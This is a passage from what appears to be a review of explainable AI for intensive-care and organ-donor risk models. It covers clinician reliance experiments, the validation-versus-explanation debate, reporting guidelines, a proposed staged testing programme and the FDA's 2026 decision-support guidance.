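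The explanations in He and colleagues' study may not faithfully describe the model. Specialists reviewed early versions, and the team added constraints that pushed the explanations towards accepted medical knowledge. In one example, a patient's glucose had risen after a cut in insulin, and the original explanation showed this combination lowering the suggested dose. The constraint reversed the sign of that effect in the explanation but did not change the model that set the dose. If the model had responded in the wrong direction, the corrected explanation would hide the fault from the doctor.

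### Averages and individuals

Nicolson and colleagues tested explanations that compare a case with similar examples, much as TrajSurv compares similar patients. Their model estimates the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image and shows similar parts of training images to explain the estimate. Nine sonographers and one doctor each judged 65 images in three stages. Their average error was 23.5 days alone, 15.7 days with the model's estimate, and 14.3 days with the explanation as well. Neither the last improvement nor the rise in appropriate reliance from 65.8% to 69.2% was significant, though a study of ten people could easily miss a moderate effect.

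The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by following it more often. The explanations raised one clinician's agreement with the model from 49% to 98% and lowered another's from 97% to 69%. Neither the clinicians' experience nor their earlier opinions of AI predicted who would benefit.

A larger study of skin cancer diagnosis found a similar spread. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% with plain AI advice to 82.7% with explanations. The gain was significant, but only 34 dermatologists improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Some of these changes must be due to chance, since anyone's score varies between sessions. A hospital that introduced explanations because of the average gain would still not know which of its doctors they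 had helped.

### Experiments on hospital and intensive-care doctors

The best test of whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model is a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, published in *JAMA* in 2023. In it, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each participant saw two cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased one. Half the participants also saw image-based explanations of the models' predictions.

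| Model | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are from a baseline of 73.0%. With the biased model, explanations reduced the loss by about 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have helped a little but did not undo the harm. Some explanations even revealed the bias. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a University of Michigan news article about the study, describes a model that relied on low bone density, which is irrelevant to the diagnosis.

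*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) studied 86 intensive-care doctors, who each prescribed fluids and a vasopressor for 16 patients with sepsis. For each patient, they saw either no advice, the doses that colleagues had chosen, an AI dose, or an AI dose with a chart of the most important features. The AI dose shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour, and the AI dose with the chart by 85 ml. The vasopressor shift was the same with and without the chart. This simple kind of explanation, which resembles TrajSurv's feature ranking, did not increase the model's influence.

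The doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 out of 5, and their ratings did not match how closely they followed the explained advice, so satisfaction is a poor substitute for measuring behaviour. Nicolson and colleagues, however, found that participants who called the explanations helpful tended to improve, but they had only ten participants and asked for their opinions afterwards.

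A model that changes clinicians' decisions does not necessarily improve them. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), physicians in a simulated ward changed their prescriptions in 105 of 228 trials after seeing AI advice. Some of that advice was unsafe, so a change could make a prescription better or worse.

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, recorded what 24 intensive-care clinicians said while treating four real sepsis patients on screen. The clinicians could step through each patient's stay and see vital signs, blood results and treatments plotted over time. The model sorts patients into 750 states and recommends fluid and vasopressor doses for each. The clinicians chose the recommended treatment about 42% of the time whether or not they saw an explanation, compared with 33% before they saw any recommendation.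 But they rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it came with a feature chart, which also increased the advice's effect on their confidence.

Half of the clinicians judged each part of the advice separately, for example giving the recommended fluid but delaying the vasopressor to see how the patient responded. Seven ignored the advice throughout, three followed or overrode it entirely depending on how certain they felt, and two always accepted at least part of it. Counting how often clinicians agreed with the advice misses most of these differences. It also can't show who was right, because nobody knows the best treatment for these patients. Every clinician saw the explanation formats in the same order, which weakens the comparison between them.

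One clinician in the study asked why a low urea should favour fluids over a vasopressor, found no answer and rejected the advice. The SHAP chart could not explain this because it showed only why the patient belonged to a particular state, not why the model recommended a treatment for that state. TrajSurv's column norms similarly leave out the step from state to risk, so they could not explain to a clinician why urea raised the risk.

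Another clinician had expected the advice to be based on the pressure in the large veins near the heart, saw urea instead, and spent extra effort trying to work out why. That effort could be useful if it led the clinician to recheck the patient. Eleven of the 24 said they would want more information from the bedside, such as an ultrasound scan or the response to raising the patient's legs. Helping a clinician decide what to check next is probably the most natural use for a stated reason like rising urea. But the experiments by Jabbour, Nagendran, Sivaraman and their colleagues measured diagnoses, doses and opinions, not whether explanations led anyone to the right test sooner.

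### Displays of a patient's course

No experiment with clinicians seems to have tested an explanation from a neural differential equation, whether a vector field or a latent trajectory. The closest system is TrajVis, which Feng and colleagues cite as an example of making trajectory models easier to interpret. It plots a patient's chronic kidney disease over time in a latent space learned by a graph-based model, beside the patient's clinical measurements. Its developers evaluated it through a user survey and a case study with a kidney specialist, which can show whether people understand and like the display but not whether it improves their decisions.

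The study of hip replacement risk by Hancox and colleagues suggests that clinicians can find an explanation helpful for understanding a model but not for making decisions. Six of the seven clinicians said the displays of patients' record histories helped them understand the model at least slightly. Only two thought the displays would be useful for clinical decisions, while three were neutral and two found them somewhat useless. Satisfaction also fell as the patient's record got longer, and the clinicians found the displays too crowded for a short appointment. A plot of 53 features over 36 hours could also be too crowded for a busy intensive-care unit.

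An experiment on TrajSurv could randomly assign clinicians to see the predicted risk alone, the risk with each feature's contribution, or the risk with the clinical courses of similar patients. It would need to include cases where the model or the explanation was wrong, and record which tests the clinicians ordered next.

### The case for validation instead of explanation

Several critics argue that a well-validated model needs no explanation, and that adding one may do harm. The main statements are by Alex John London (2019), Babic and colleagues (2021), and Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021). Put together, their argument runs roughly as follows:

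1. Patients benefit from accurate and reliable predictions, and researchers can test for these without knowing how a model works.
2. Medicine already accepts this standard for treatments. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked.
3. Explanations added to a complex model after training do not reliably show why it made a particular prediction.
4. Clinicians may still find them convincing, and so trust predictions that are wrong.
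5. Hospitals should therefore demand thorough validation, and should not require explanations or accept them in its place.

*Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a 2026 position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, argues that trust in AI should rest on demonstrated performance, including in subgroups of patients.

Validation answers the most important question, but only for the groups someone thought to examine. In the earlier example of falling urea, nobody would notice the error without checking the dialysis patients separately, but an explanation that mentioned urea might prompt that check.

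The comparison with drugs is only partly right. Medical history supports London's suspicion of plausible mechanisms. Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack seemed certain to save lives, but a large trial found that they increased deaths. However, evidence from one hospital transfers less easily for a model than for a drug, because a model's inputs depend on local habits of testing and charting, while a drug such as aspirin is the same substance in every hospital.

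The third premise applies well to column norms but less well to risk contributions, which add up to the model's actual output.

The evidence for the fourth premise is mixed. Jackson and colleagues found three studies in which explanations made wrong advice more persuasive. But in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations if anything slightly reduced the harm from biased models. The data don't show that explanations generally make clinicians more gullible or that they generally protect them from bad advice.

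### Errors, objections and research

Defenders of explanations reply, among other things, that explanations help clinicians detect errors. Some evidence supports this, but the effects are small. In a study of genetic syndromes, *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025), wrong AI predictions lowered participants' confidence by 0.154 points with explanations and 0.056 without, and the uncertainty was large. *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors* reports on the opposite error, rejecting good advice. In 359 cases where the AI was right and the doctor was initially wrong, the doctor's final answer was still wrong in 170 with plain advice and in 160 with explanations.

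Explanations may be better at helping developers find errors, because developers can study thousands of them without the pressure doctors face when they see one at a time. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (2025) recommends comparing the main contributors to correct and incorrect predictions, and checking whether features such as age or race have too much weight. For TrajSurv, developers could take patients with low predicted risk and compare the risk contributions of those who died with those who survived. If falling urea often contributed to the low predictions for patients who died, the developers would have a reason to check whether those patients had received dialysis.

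Another reply is that people need reasons to object. A family told only that a patient has a 60% risk of death can dispute the number but not the reasons behind it. If they learn that the model relied on a blood result from a contaminated sample, they or the doctor can ask for a new prediction. This argument requires explanations to be faithful, because objecting to a reason the model did not use achieves nothing, but it does not require them to improve average accuracy. Babic and colleagues make a similar point about accountability, arguing that a rationale produced after the fact does not show how the model reached its output.

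Explanations may also guide research, for instance by suggesting that a group of patients shares an unrecognised course of illness. Such explanations can be wrong fairly often and still be useful, provided researchers test them before anyone acts on them. TrajSurv's four courses of illness are more useful as research hypotheses than as labels at the bedside.

### Models simple enough to inspect

In a 2019 paper, Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use models simple enough for people to inspect directly, such as short lists of rules or scores that add up a few points, instead of black boxes with or without explanations. She reasons that a separate explanation of a complex model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model would make the model unnecessary. She also disputes that simple models are much less accurate when the inputs are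 meaningful measurements. Many different models often fit such data with similar accuracy, so at least one of them may well be simple.

The pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective shows why this view is appealing. Researchers discovered the problem because a rule-based model trained on the same data contained an explicit rule linking asthma to lower risk. A neural network predicted more accurately and had probably learned the same pattern, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because nobody could see what else it had learned.

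It is unclear how much accuracy a simple model would lose in TrajSurv's task. TrajSurv ranked patients better than the SOFA-only model, but SOFA was not fitted to these patients. A fairer comparison would be a short points score trained on the same 53 features, plus a few recent changes in their values. If that score came close to TrajSurv's C-index, a hospital might reasonably prefer it. CoxSig is only a partial compromise, because few doctors could make sense of its long list of path summaries.

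Simple models share some of the problems described in the earlier sections. A points score that included both haemoglobin and haematocrit could still divide the points between them almost arbitrarily. It would also pick up the effects of treatment and charting, because it would be fitted to the same records. The advantage of a points score is that people who inspect it can see such faults before it is used on patients.

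### When the risk is right but the reason is wrong

Suppose a patient has an abdominal infection. Mainly because lactate has risen, TrajSurv predicts a 40% risk of death, which is accurate for similar patients. But the screen ranks features by column norm and puts urea first, so the clinician investigates the kidneys first and finds the infection several hours later.

The critics' view fits this patient well. Given only the risk, the clinician would know that something was seriously wrong and would look for the cause without being steered towards the kidneys. The experiment by He and colleagues supports the critics' worry, because the same suggested doses brought less benefit when they came with senseless explanations. In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed a correct diagnosis 94% of the time even when the step-by-step argument for it was wrong. That is harmless if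 only the diagnosis matters, but this patient's clinician would use the explanation to choose the next test.

The clinician might notice the lactate and dismiss the stated reason, as a defender of explanations could hope. But the clinician might also dismiss the correct risk, much as the clinician puzzled by urea rejected the whole recommendation. Rudin's approach prevents this particular mistake, because the points in a simple score are the actual reasons for its total. Replacing column norms with risk contributions would also put lactate first, without giving up TrajSurv.

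### When both are wrong

For the patient on dialysis, the model predicts a risk of 12% when it should be 40%. The screen shows falling urea as the reason for the low risk. That is why the model's prediction is low, but falling urea does not mean this patient is at low risk.

Validation protects this patient only if someone has tested the model separately on people receiving dialysis. If that test reveals the error, the hospital can switch the model off for all of them, so no individual doctor has to spot it. Without the test, the clinician sees a reassuring number and nothing to indicate that it is wrong.

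The explanation here contains a clue, because clinicians know that dialysis removes urea. They may therefore recognise the mistake more easily than the participants in Jabbour and colleagues' study recognised a bias in an X-ray model. But that study is a good reason not to rely on clinicians noticing, since its participants lost accuracy even when explanations pointed to something irrelevant. If the model were a simple score, its developers could see before anyone used it that falling urea subtracts points and that dialysis is not included, though they would still have to realise that this matters.

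For a model like TrajSurv, risk contributions are therefore safest to use during development at present. Developers and intensive-care doctors could review them together, look for patients in whom a treatment directly changes a measurement, and test the model's calibration in those groups. Until an experiment shows that the reasons improve bedside decisions, there is a stronger case for displaying the risk than the reasons for it, with a warning for patients in whom the model is known to fail.

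## What validation clinicians would need

Before acting on a model's explanation, clinicians need evidence for three claims: that the prediction is accurate for patients like theirs, that the explanation is right about those patients, and that patients do better when staff use the model. Most studies of these models focus on the first. Clinicians may then take an accurate prediction as proof of an explanation that nobody has tested.

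### Time to death in potential organ donors

The model closest to a real decision concerns organ donation. In *Deep learning unlocks the true potential of organ donation after circulatory death*, Sun, De Brouwer and colleagues (2025) trained an ODE-RNN to predict how soon intensive-care patients die after doctors withdraw life support and remove the breathing tube. Some of these patients could donate organs, but the organs deteriorate while the circulation fails. Transplant centres usually accept a liver if the patient dies within 30 minutes and a kidney if the patient dies within 60, and they sometimes allow twice as long. If the patient lives longer, the surgical team leaves without organs, as happens to an estimated 40% of the teams that set out in Britain.

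The model uses 25 measurements that change over time, such as heart rate and blood pressure, and five fixed features, such as age. Its latent state changes continuously between measurements and jumps at each new one. A final network gives separate probabilities of death within 30 minutes, between 30 and 60 minutes, between 60 and 120 minutes, and after 120 minutes.

Sun and colleagues used records of 3,238 adults at Yale New Haven Hospital, training the model on patients treated before 2021 and testing it on later ones. They then tested it on 1,908 patients from six other hospitals.

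| Result in the six other hospitals | Within 30 minutes | Within 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who died in that time | 64.1% | 71.3% |
| Accuracy of the model | 95.3% | 95.4% |
| Correct when it predicted death in that time | 96.1% | 95.8% |
| Correct when it predicted a longer survival | 94.9% | 93.9% |

If all 1,908 patients had been potential donors, the 60-minute figures would mean about 58 wasted journeys and 32 missed donors. Sending a team to every patient would have wasted 547 journeys. A model this accurate could therefore be very useful even if nobody could explain it.

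The comparison with current practice is weak evidence for the model, because the study's version of the standard checklist from the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS) apparently predicted an early death for everyone. Its scores of 64.1% and 71.3% are exactly the shares of patients who died in time. A better comparison is the GRU, a recurrent network without a differential equation, which scored 94.2% and 93.2%. The differential equation therefore seems to add one or two percentage points.

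The calibration error in the other hospitals was 0.024. Researchers calculate it by grouping patients by predicted probability, finding the gap between the average prediction and the observed rate in each group, and averaging the gaps over all patients. An average gap of 2.4 percentage points is small, but predicting the average risk for everyone would also give a small gap, and it wouldn't help clinicians choose between patients. The UNOS checklist had an error of 0.032 even though it ranked patients about as well as chance (an AUC of 0.508 at 30 minutes).

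The average calibration error can also be low when predictions in the middle of the range are wrong. Suppose 5% of patients had predictions near 50% that were wrong by 20 points. Those errors would add only 0.01 to the average, yet a team would hesitate over these patients. Sun and colleagues report good calibration at low and high probabilities and suggest that readers could take the probabilities at face value, but that advice needs more support for predictions in the middle of the range.

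The six hospitals also belong to Yale New Haven Health, the same system as the training hospital, so they may share record software and care practices. Hospitals elsewhere may withdraw life support differently, and the model's inputs don't include sedatives or opioids. Some patients in the study would have been ineligible to donate. Sun and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and hope for a study in actual donors.

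A live study would also ensure that the model used only readings from before the breathing tube was removed, because the system would have to give its prediction before anyone touched the tube. Half of the Yale patients died within about seven minutes of removal, so if a nurse recorded it a few minutes late, the model would have received readings from a patient who was already dying. Nothing in the paper shows that this happened. Sun and colleagues also trained models on data up to 12 hours before removal, and the ODE-RNN again did best. For a team that has to travel, the accuracy of that early prediction matters more than last-minute accuracy.

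### Why the reflexes ranked last

Sun and colleagues explained the model with permutation importance, which shuffles one feature at a time among patients. Heart rate ranked first, followed by breathing rate, blood pressure, oxygen saturation and the Glasgow Coma Scale. The corneal reflex (blinking when something touches the eye) and the gag reflex ranked last, although transplant surgeons often use them to judge how soon a patient will die.

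This does not show that the surgeons are wrong. One possible reason that shuffling the reflexes hardly reduces the model's accuracy is that the coma score also reflects brain damage. If the two usually agree, the model can still rely on the coma score. Shuffling the coma score and both reflexes together would show how much the model depends on all the neurological information.

Staff may also have rarely recorded the reflexes. If one patient in ten had a recorded reflex, and shuffling it lowered accuracy among those patients by 10 points, accuracy over the whole group would fall by only 1 point. Repeating the test in patients with recorded reflexes would correct for this.

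The choice of patients could also affect the ranking. Many people who donate after circulatory death have a devastating brain injury, whereas this study included intensive-care patients of all kinds. Reflexes might rank much higher among actual donors, so until someone checks, the ranking is not a reason to stop testing reflexes.

The second explanation is a two-dimensional map of patients. Sun and colleagues used a method called PHATE to place patients near each other if the model computed similar lists of numbers for them just before its final prediction. Patients who died within two hours formed one group and those who lived longer formed another. As with SurvLatent ODE's clot-risk groups, this separation is expected because the model bases its prediction on the same numbers.

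When Sun and colleagues coloured the map by heart rate, the range of a patient's heart rate varied with the time to death but the average did not. They suggest that variation matters more than the average. The range may instead reflect the length of the record, because they defined it as the average of the five highest readings minus the average of the five lowest. If a stable patient's readings scatter around the same average with a standard deviation of 10 beats a minute, this range is about 15 with ten readings and about 40 with a hundred. Comparing patients with equally long records would distinguish the two explanations.

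They also divided the patients who died within two hours into three clusters, picked the one whose patients seemed to live longer, and tested how it differed from the others. Because they chose the cluster and tested it on the same patients, the p-values make the differences look more certain than they are.

The map covers only the Yale patients, and the paper does not state which patients the importance ranking is based on. The external test therefore supports the predictions but does not show that heart rate would rank first at another hospital or that the same clusters would appear there.

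### TrajSurv against simpler models

Even the evidence about TrajSurv's predictions is mixed. Zeng and colleagues compared it with a random survival forest and with a Cox model that used only SOFA scores calculated every four hours. Lower Brier scores are better.

| Model | C-index, MIMIC-III | Brier score, MIMIC-III | C-index, eICU | Brier score, eICU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrajSurv | 0.803 | 0.056 | 0.823 | 0.044 |
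| Random survival forest | 0.784 | 0.053 | 0.804 | 0.042 |
| Cox model with SOFA scores | 0.754 | 0.053 | 0.755 | 0.044 |

TrajSurv ranked patients best in both databases. Out of 1,000 comparable pairs, it would order about 19 more pairs correctly than the forest. With only a fifth of the MIMIC-III patients for training, this lead shrank to about 6 pairs. The forest had a better Brier score than TrajSurv in both databases, and the model that used only SOFA scores also had a better one on MIMIC-III. These differences are small, but they give a hospital that acts when predicted risk exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 20%, no reason to prefer TrajSurv's probabilities.

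Zeng and colleagues also plotted TrajSurv's calibration on MIMIC-III. Calibration was good at the median follow-up time, but the model slightly underestimated risk at the earlier time they checked and slightly overestimated it at the later one. Underestimating the risk of early death is the more worrying error in intensive care, because patients who may die early need attention soonest.

Zeng and colleagues tested TrajSurv in new hospitals by training it on MIMIC-III and applying it to 4,000 eICU patients. Its C-index was 0.760, compared with 0.823 for a version trained on eICU. A Cox model with SOFA scores, also trained on eICU, reached 0.755. So a hospital that used TrajSurv trained elsewhere might rank its patients about as well as one that fitted a simple SOFA model to its own records. The comparison is rough because the test patients differed.

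The Brier score was lower in this test (0.038) than in the training hospital (0.056), but this is not evidence that the model became more accurate, because Brier scores tend to fall when fewer patients die. If everyone's outcome were known at a fixed time, predicting the average risk for every patient would score 0.079 in a group with 8.6% mortality, as in MIMIC-III, and 0.064 in one with 6.8%, as in eICU. A calibration plot for the eICU patients would be more informative, and so would separate results for each hospital, since the model can fail at some hospitals even when its average result is good.

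The two databases also have different lists of 53 features. Lactate appears only on the MIMIC-III list, and albumin only on the eICU list. Zeng and colleagues do not explain how they handled the mismatch. The mismatch also matters for explanations, because a model without lactate may attribute the same risk to another feature. They tested only the predictions across databases, not the feature ranking or the four courses of illness.

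### Two sets of results for SurvLatent ODE

SurvLatent ODE shows how much a model's score depends on who tests it and how. Moon and colleagues tested their model on MIMIC-III and reported AUCs of 0.920, 0.883 and 0.831 at hours 35, 81 and 150, with Brier scores of 0.022, 0.044 and 0.079. When Zeng and colleagues reran the model on their own version of MIMIC-III, its average AUC was 0.745.

Both papers also include the models Dynamic-DeepHit and Recurrent Deep Survival Machines, which combines a recurrent network with a mixture of standard survival curves.

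| Model | Average of the three AUCs in Moon and colleagues | AUC in Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SurvLatent ODE | 0.878 | 0.745 |
| Dynamic-DeepHit | 0.853 | 0.748 |
| Recurrent Deep Survival Machines | 0.812 | 0.757 |

All three models did worse in the second study, so much of the drop probably comes from differences in how the two studies tested them. Moon and colleagues included 21,728 patients who were still at risk after 36 hours, of whom 10.5% died, and measured survival from hour 36. Zeng and colleagues included 20,258 admissions with 8.6% mortality and measured survival from each patient's last usable reading, which could be many hours earlier. They also averaged the AUC over different time points, used 53 features instead of 42, and divided the patients differently.

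The models' ranking also reversed. One possible reason is that Zeng and colleagues removed hours with 20 or fewer recorded features. SurvLatent ODE also learns from which values are missing, so deleting whole hours may have hurt it more than the others. Another possible reason is that researchers often tune their own model better than a rival's, and each paper's new model came first in its own comparison. A fair test would need an independent group to run all the models on the same patients, starting from the same hour.

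### What the guidelines ask

Three widely used guidelines cover different parts of this evidence. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that researchers should report when they develop or test a prediction model. The items include the source of the data, the handling of missing values, calibration, and performance in important subgroups. Another item covers the treatments that patients received and how the researchers dealt with them. Reporting this for TrajSurv would have drawn attention to dialysis. Researchers should also report what to do when input data are poor or missing at the time of use.

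None of the items covers whether an explanation is correct. TRIPOD+AI is also a guide to reporting, not a test of quality, so an honest report of a poor model can meet it. Collins and colleagues warn that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model." A test supports a model only for the places, patients and period it included.

Readers can use *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) to judge a model's quality. It has 16 questions about how researchers built the model and 18 about how they tested it. Reviewers use the answers to rate concerns about quality, bias and relevance as low, high or unclear. One question is whether the inputs would be available when staff intend to use the model. The organ-donor model easily meets this condition at extubation, but a team that must leave hours earlier would need the early version. Other questions cover leaks between training and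 test data and whether the evaluation included calibration, but no question covers explanations.

DECIDE-AI applies when a system first influences the care of real patients on a small scale. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, compare this step to the early phases of drug trials, which look for harm before a large trial measures benefit. Their guideline has 17 AI-specific items and 10 general ones, and emphasizes safety and how people use the system. According to *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, which reproduces the checklist, researchers should describe the intended users, the system's place in care and its possible effect on patients' outcomes.

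According to *New reporting guidelines for healthcare AIs released*, a summary of DECIDE-AI, the experts who developed the guideline considered an item on interpretability but left it out because a system's clinical value may not depend on whether people can interpret it. They also left out users' trust because researchers have no accepted way to measure it. Both decisions are reasonable for a guideline about whole systems, but as a result a study could satisfy every item in all three guidelines while showing clinicians a feature ranking that nobody had checked.

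Two further guidelines, SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI, apply to the plans and reports of clinical trials. CONSORT-AI covers how people interact with the system, what skills they need and what errors occurred, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*. A trial of explanations could use these items to record when an explanation misled a clinician.

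### What happened with a sepsis model

The best-known example of weak validation is a sepsis model sold by Epic Systems, whose software holds the records of many American hospitals. Hundreds of hospitals had access to the model before Wong and colleagues, who were independent of Epic, published a large test in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. Across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, the model's AUC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18% of stays.

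In a later Michigan study, published in *NEJM AI* in 2024, Kamran and colleagues found that the model ranked patients at roughly chance level on predictions made before clinicians had recognised the illness. Much of its apparent skill came from data that existed because doctors already suspected sepsis. The health-news site STAT had reported in 2021 that the model's inputs included antibiotic orders. A faithful explanation could have exposed this problem, because a doctor who saw "antibiotics ordered" as the reason for an alert would have known the alert was late.

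TrajSurv may have a similar weakness, since it learns from hours in which staff ordered large panels of blood tests. Its developers could measure its accuracy separately on predictions made before any major change in treatment. If accuracy fell sharply, the model's predictions would mostly reflect what clinicians already knew.

Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) found a better result for the sepsis model in a randomised trial at an emergency department in Cleveland, where staff saw a warning from Epic's model for about half of nearly 600 patients. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the warning and 3.0 hours without it. The warning also went to a pharmacist, which may explain much of the difference. Still, even a model with mediocre accuracy can help when it prompts the right person to act. Accuracy alone isn't enough if nobody can act on the prediction, so only a study of the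 model in use can show whether it helps.

### A programme for testing an explanation

Researchers could test an explanation as they test a drug, starting where mistakes can't harm anyone. Suppose a hospital wants to show TrajSurv's risk contributions beside each prediction so that clinicians know what to check next. The numerical limits below are suggestions, but the hospital should set its own before it sees the results.

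Validation should start with simulation because it is the only setting in which researchers know the right answer. They could keep the real times of blood tests from MIMIC-III and generate the results and deaths from a known rule. The rule should include complications that occur in practice, such as a treatment that lowers urea without lowering the risk of death, or a test that doctors order only when they are worried. Researchers would then train the model and check how often its contributions identify the causes built into the rule. They should run the same check on a simple list of the patient's most abnormal results. If the contributions identify the causes no more often than the list does, the work should stop there, because clinicians can already see which results are abnormal.

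An explanation that passes should then stay the same when the model is retrained. The team could train 20 versions of the model on different samples of patients, some without the contrastive loss, and compare the main reason each version gives for the same patient's risk. Related measurements, such as haemoglobin and haematocrit, should count as one reason. The team could reasonably stop if, for a typical patient, the main reason changes in more than one version in ten. For example, the explanation would fail if the main reason was the kidneys in 12 versions and the liver in eight.

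Comparing explanations across hospitals takes more care because the patients differ. Models for a heart-surgery unit and a general unit may rank variables differently because their patients have different illnesses, and both rankings could be right. To find out whether the patients or the models cause the difference, researchers should run each hospital's model on the same patients. If the models predict equally well for those patients but their explanations differ, the hospitals should not display the explanations.

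The spread across the 20 versions also measures uncertainty for each patient. Suppose urea adds 0.5 to a patient's log-risk on average, with a range of 0.1 to 0.9 across versions, while lactate adds 0.4, with a range of 0.3 to 0.5. A ranked list would put urea first, but the data do not support that order. The ranges should also cover several plausible curves between blood tests. In the simulation, researchers can check whether ranges meant to contain the true contribution 90% of the time do. If they contain it only 70% of the time, the screen would give false confidence and should not go further.

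The screen should indicate when no main reason is clear. If that happened for most patients, the hospital would gain little from the display, even if the explanations for the other patients were excellent.

The next step is to run the system silently, on live data but without showing clinicians the results. This shows whether results arrive in time and whether predictions remain calibrated in the hospital's own patients. A common rule of thumb is that such a test should include at least 100 deaths. At 8.6% mortality, that means about 1,160 patients, and far more to check smaller groups such as people on dialysis.

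Silent running can also test the model's reasons. Doctors who have not seen the model's output could review each patient's record a few days later and name the main cause of deterioration. Researchers would compare their answers with the reason the model gave at the time and with the list of most abnormal results. Two reviewers will sometimes disagree, so how often they agree with each other is a realistic target for the model. The hospital should stop if the model is badly calibrated for a group of patients the hospital cannot exclude, or if the model's reasons match the reviewers' answers no better than the list does.

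If the silent period goes well, a few clinicians could start using the display under close observation, the stage that DECIDE-AI covers. Observers would record whether clinicians understand the reasons, what they check as a result and how long it takes. If a misleading reason causes even one serious delay, the team should pause the study until it knows why.

Showing that explanations help requires a randomised trial in which some intensive-care units display the predicted risk alone and others display it with an explanation. Randomising whole units is better than randomising patients, because a doctor who has learned from the explanations may apply that knowledge to all their patients. A third group of units with no display would test whether the prediction itself helps.

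The main outcome should match the purpose of the explanation. If the explanation is supposed to guide the next check, researchers could measure how often clinicians find the cause of deterioration within six hours. Detecting an improvement from 60% to 65% would take about 1,470 patients in each group, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Detecting a fall in mortality from 8.6% to 7.6% would take almost 11,700 in each group. Randomising units instead of patients would raise both numbers. The smaller trial is feasible for a group of hospitals, but researchers should still count deaths and unnecessary tests in case faster searching does harm.

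The trial should end early if units with explanations find causes more slowly or follow wrong predictions more often. If it finds no worthwhile difference, the hospital should stop showing the explanations and keep showing the predicted risk only if the prediction has proved useful. Clinicians may like the explanations, but the reliance experiments showed that this is weak evidence that they help.

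Explanations also need monitoring after a successful trial. A new laboratory machine, a change in dialysis policy or an update to the record software can alter what a measurement means. The hospital could track how often each group of measurements appears as the main reason, and have doctors review a random sample of patients every month. If kidney results became the main reason twice as often while the mix of patients stayed the same, staff should hide the reasons until they find the cause. Retraining changes the explanations as well as the predictions, so a retrained model should have to pass the stability tests and another silent period before clinicians see its explanations.

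## What regulators require

A company that wanted to sell a model like TrajSurv to hospitals in the United States would first have to find out whether the law counts the software as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, publishes guidance on how it interprets the exemption.

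The FDA replaced that guidance on 6 January 2026 and made a small correction on 29 January. Critics had complained that the 2022 version added conditions with arguably no basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Lawyers disagree about how much changed. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental, while Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, consider them more than minor and find it unusual that the FDA did not ask for public comment.

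### The American exemption

Software is exempt only if it meets all four conditions in the statute. The table applies these conditions, as the FDA interprets them in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), to a tool like TrajSurv.

| Condition for exemption | A TrajSurv-like mortality tool |
|---|---|
| The software does not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from measuring equipment | Probably fails, because it analyses repeated measurements |
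| It displays or analyses medical information | Single blood results qualify, but a series that forms a pattern does not |
| It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | Depends on the use, and a warning that calls for immediate action fails |
| The professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation | Fails if the decision is urgent, and otherwise depends on what the company discloses |

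The FDA defines a pattern as "multiple, sequential, or repeated measurements" of a signal or from a system that acquires signals. It recognizes a continuum between a single sample and continuous monitoring, and gives examples along it. Software that checks hourly heart rate and oxygen readings for deterioration is a device. So is software that estimates the size of a heart attack from repeated tests over 24 hours for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. But software can be exempt if it interprets a hospital patient's daily panel of basic blood tests and suggests several options for intravenous fluids.

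TrajSurv has about four usable hours of data per patient, which puts it between the daily panel and the hourly readings. The troponin example is probably the best guide, because it shows that a few blood tests can form a pattern when the software interprets how they change. Zeng and colleagues present TrajSurv's use of changes as an advantage over methods that explain single values, but for the FDA it is a reason to regulate the model.

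The FDA has become more lenient about risk scores. Its 2022 guidance treated a risk score for a specific disease as a specific output, which disqualified the software from exemption from the device rules. Under the new guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce those rules against software that gives only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA's examples include the risk of future cardiovascular events and the risk of death within 90 days or one year of a lung transplant.

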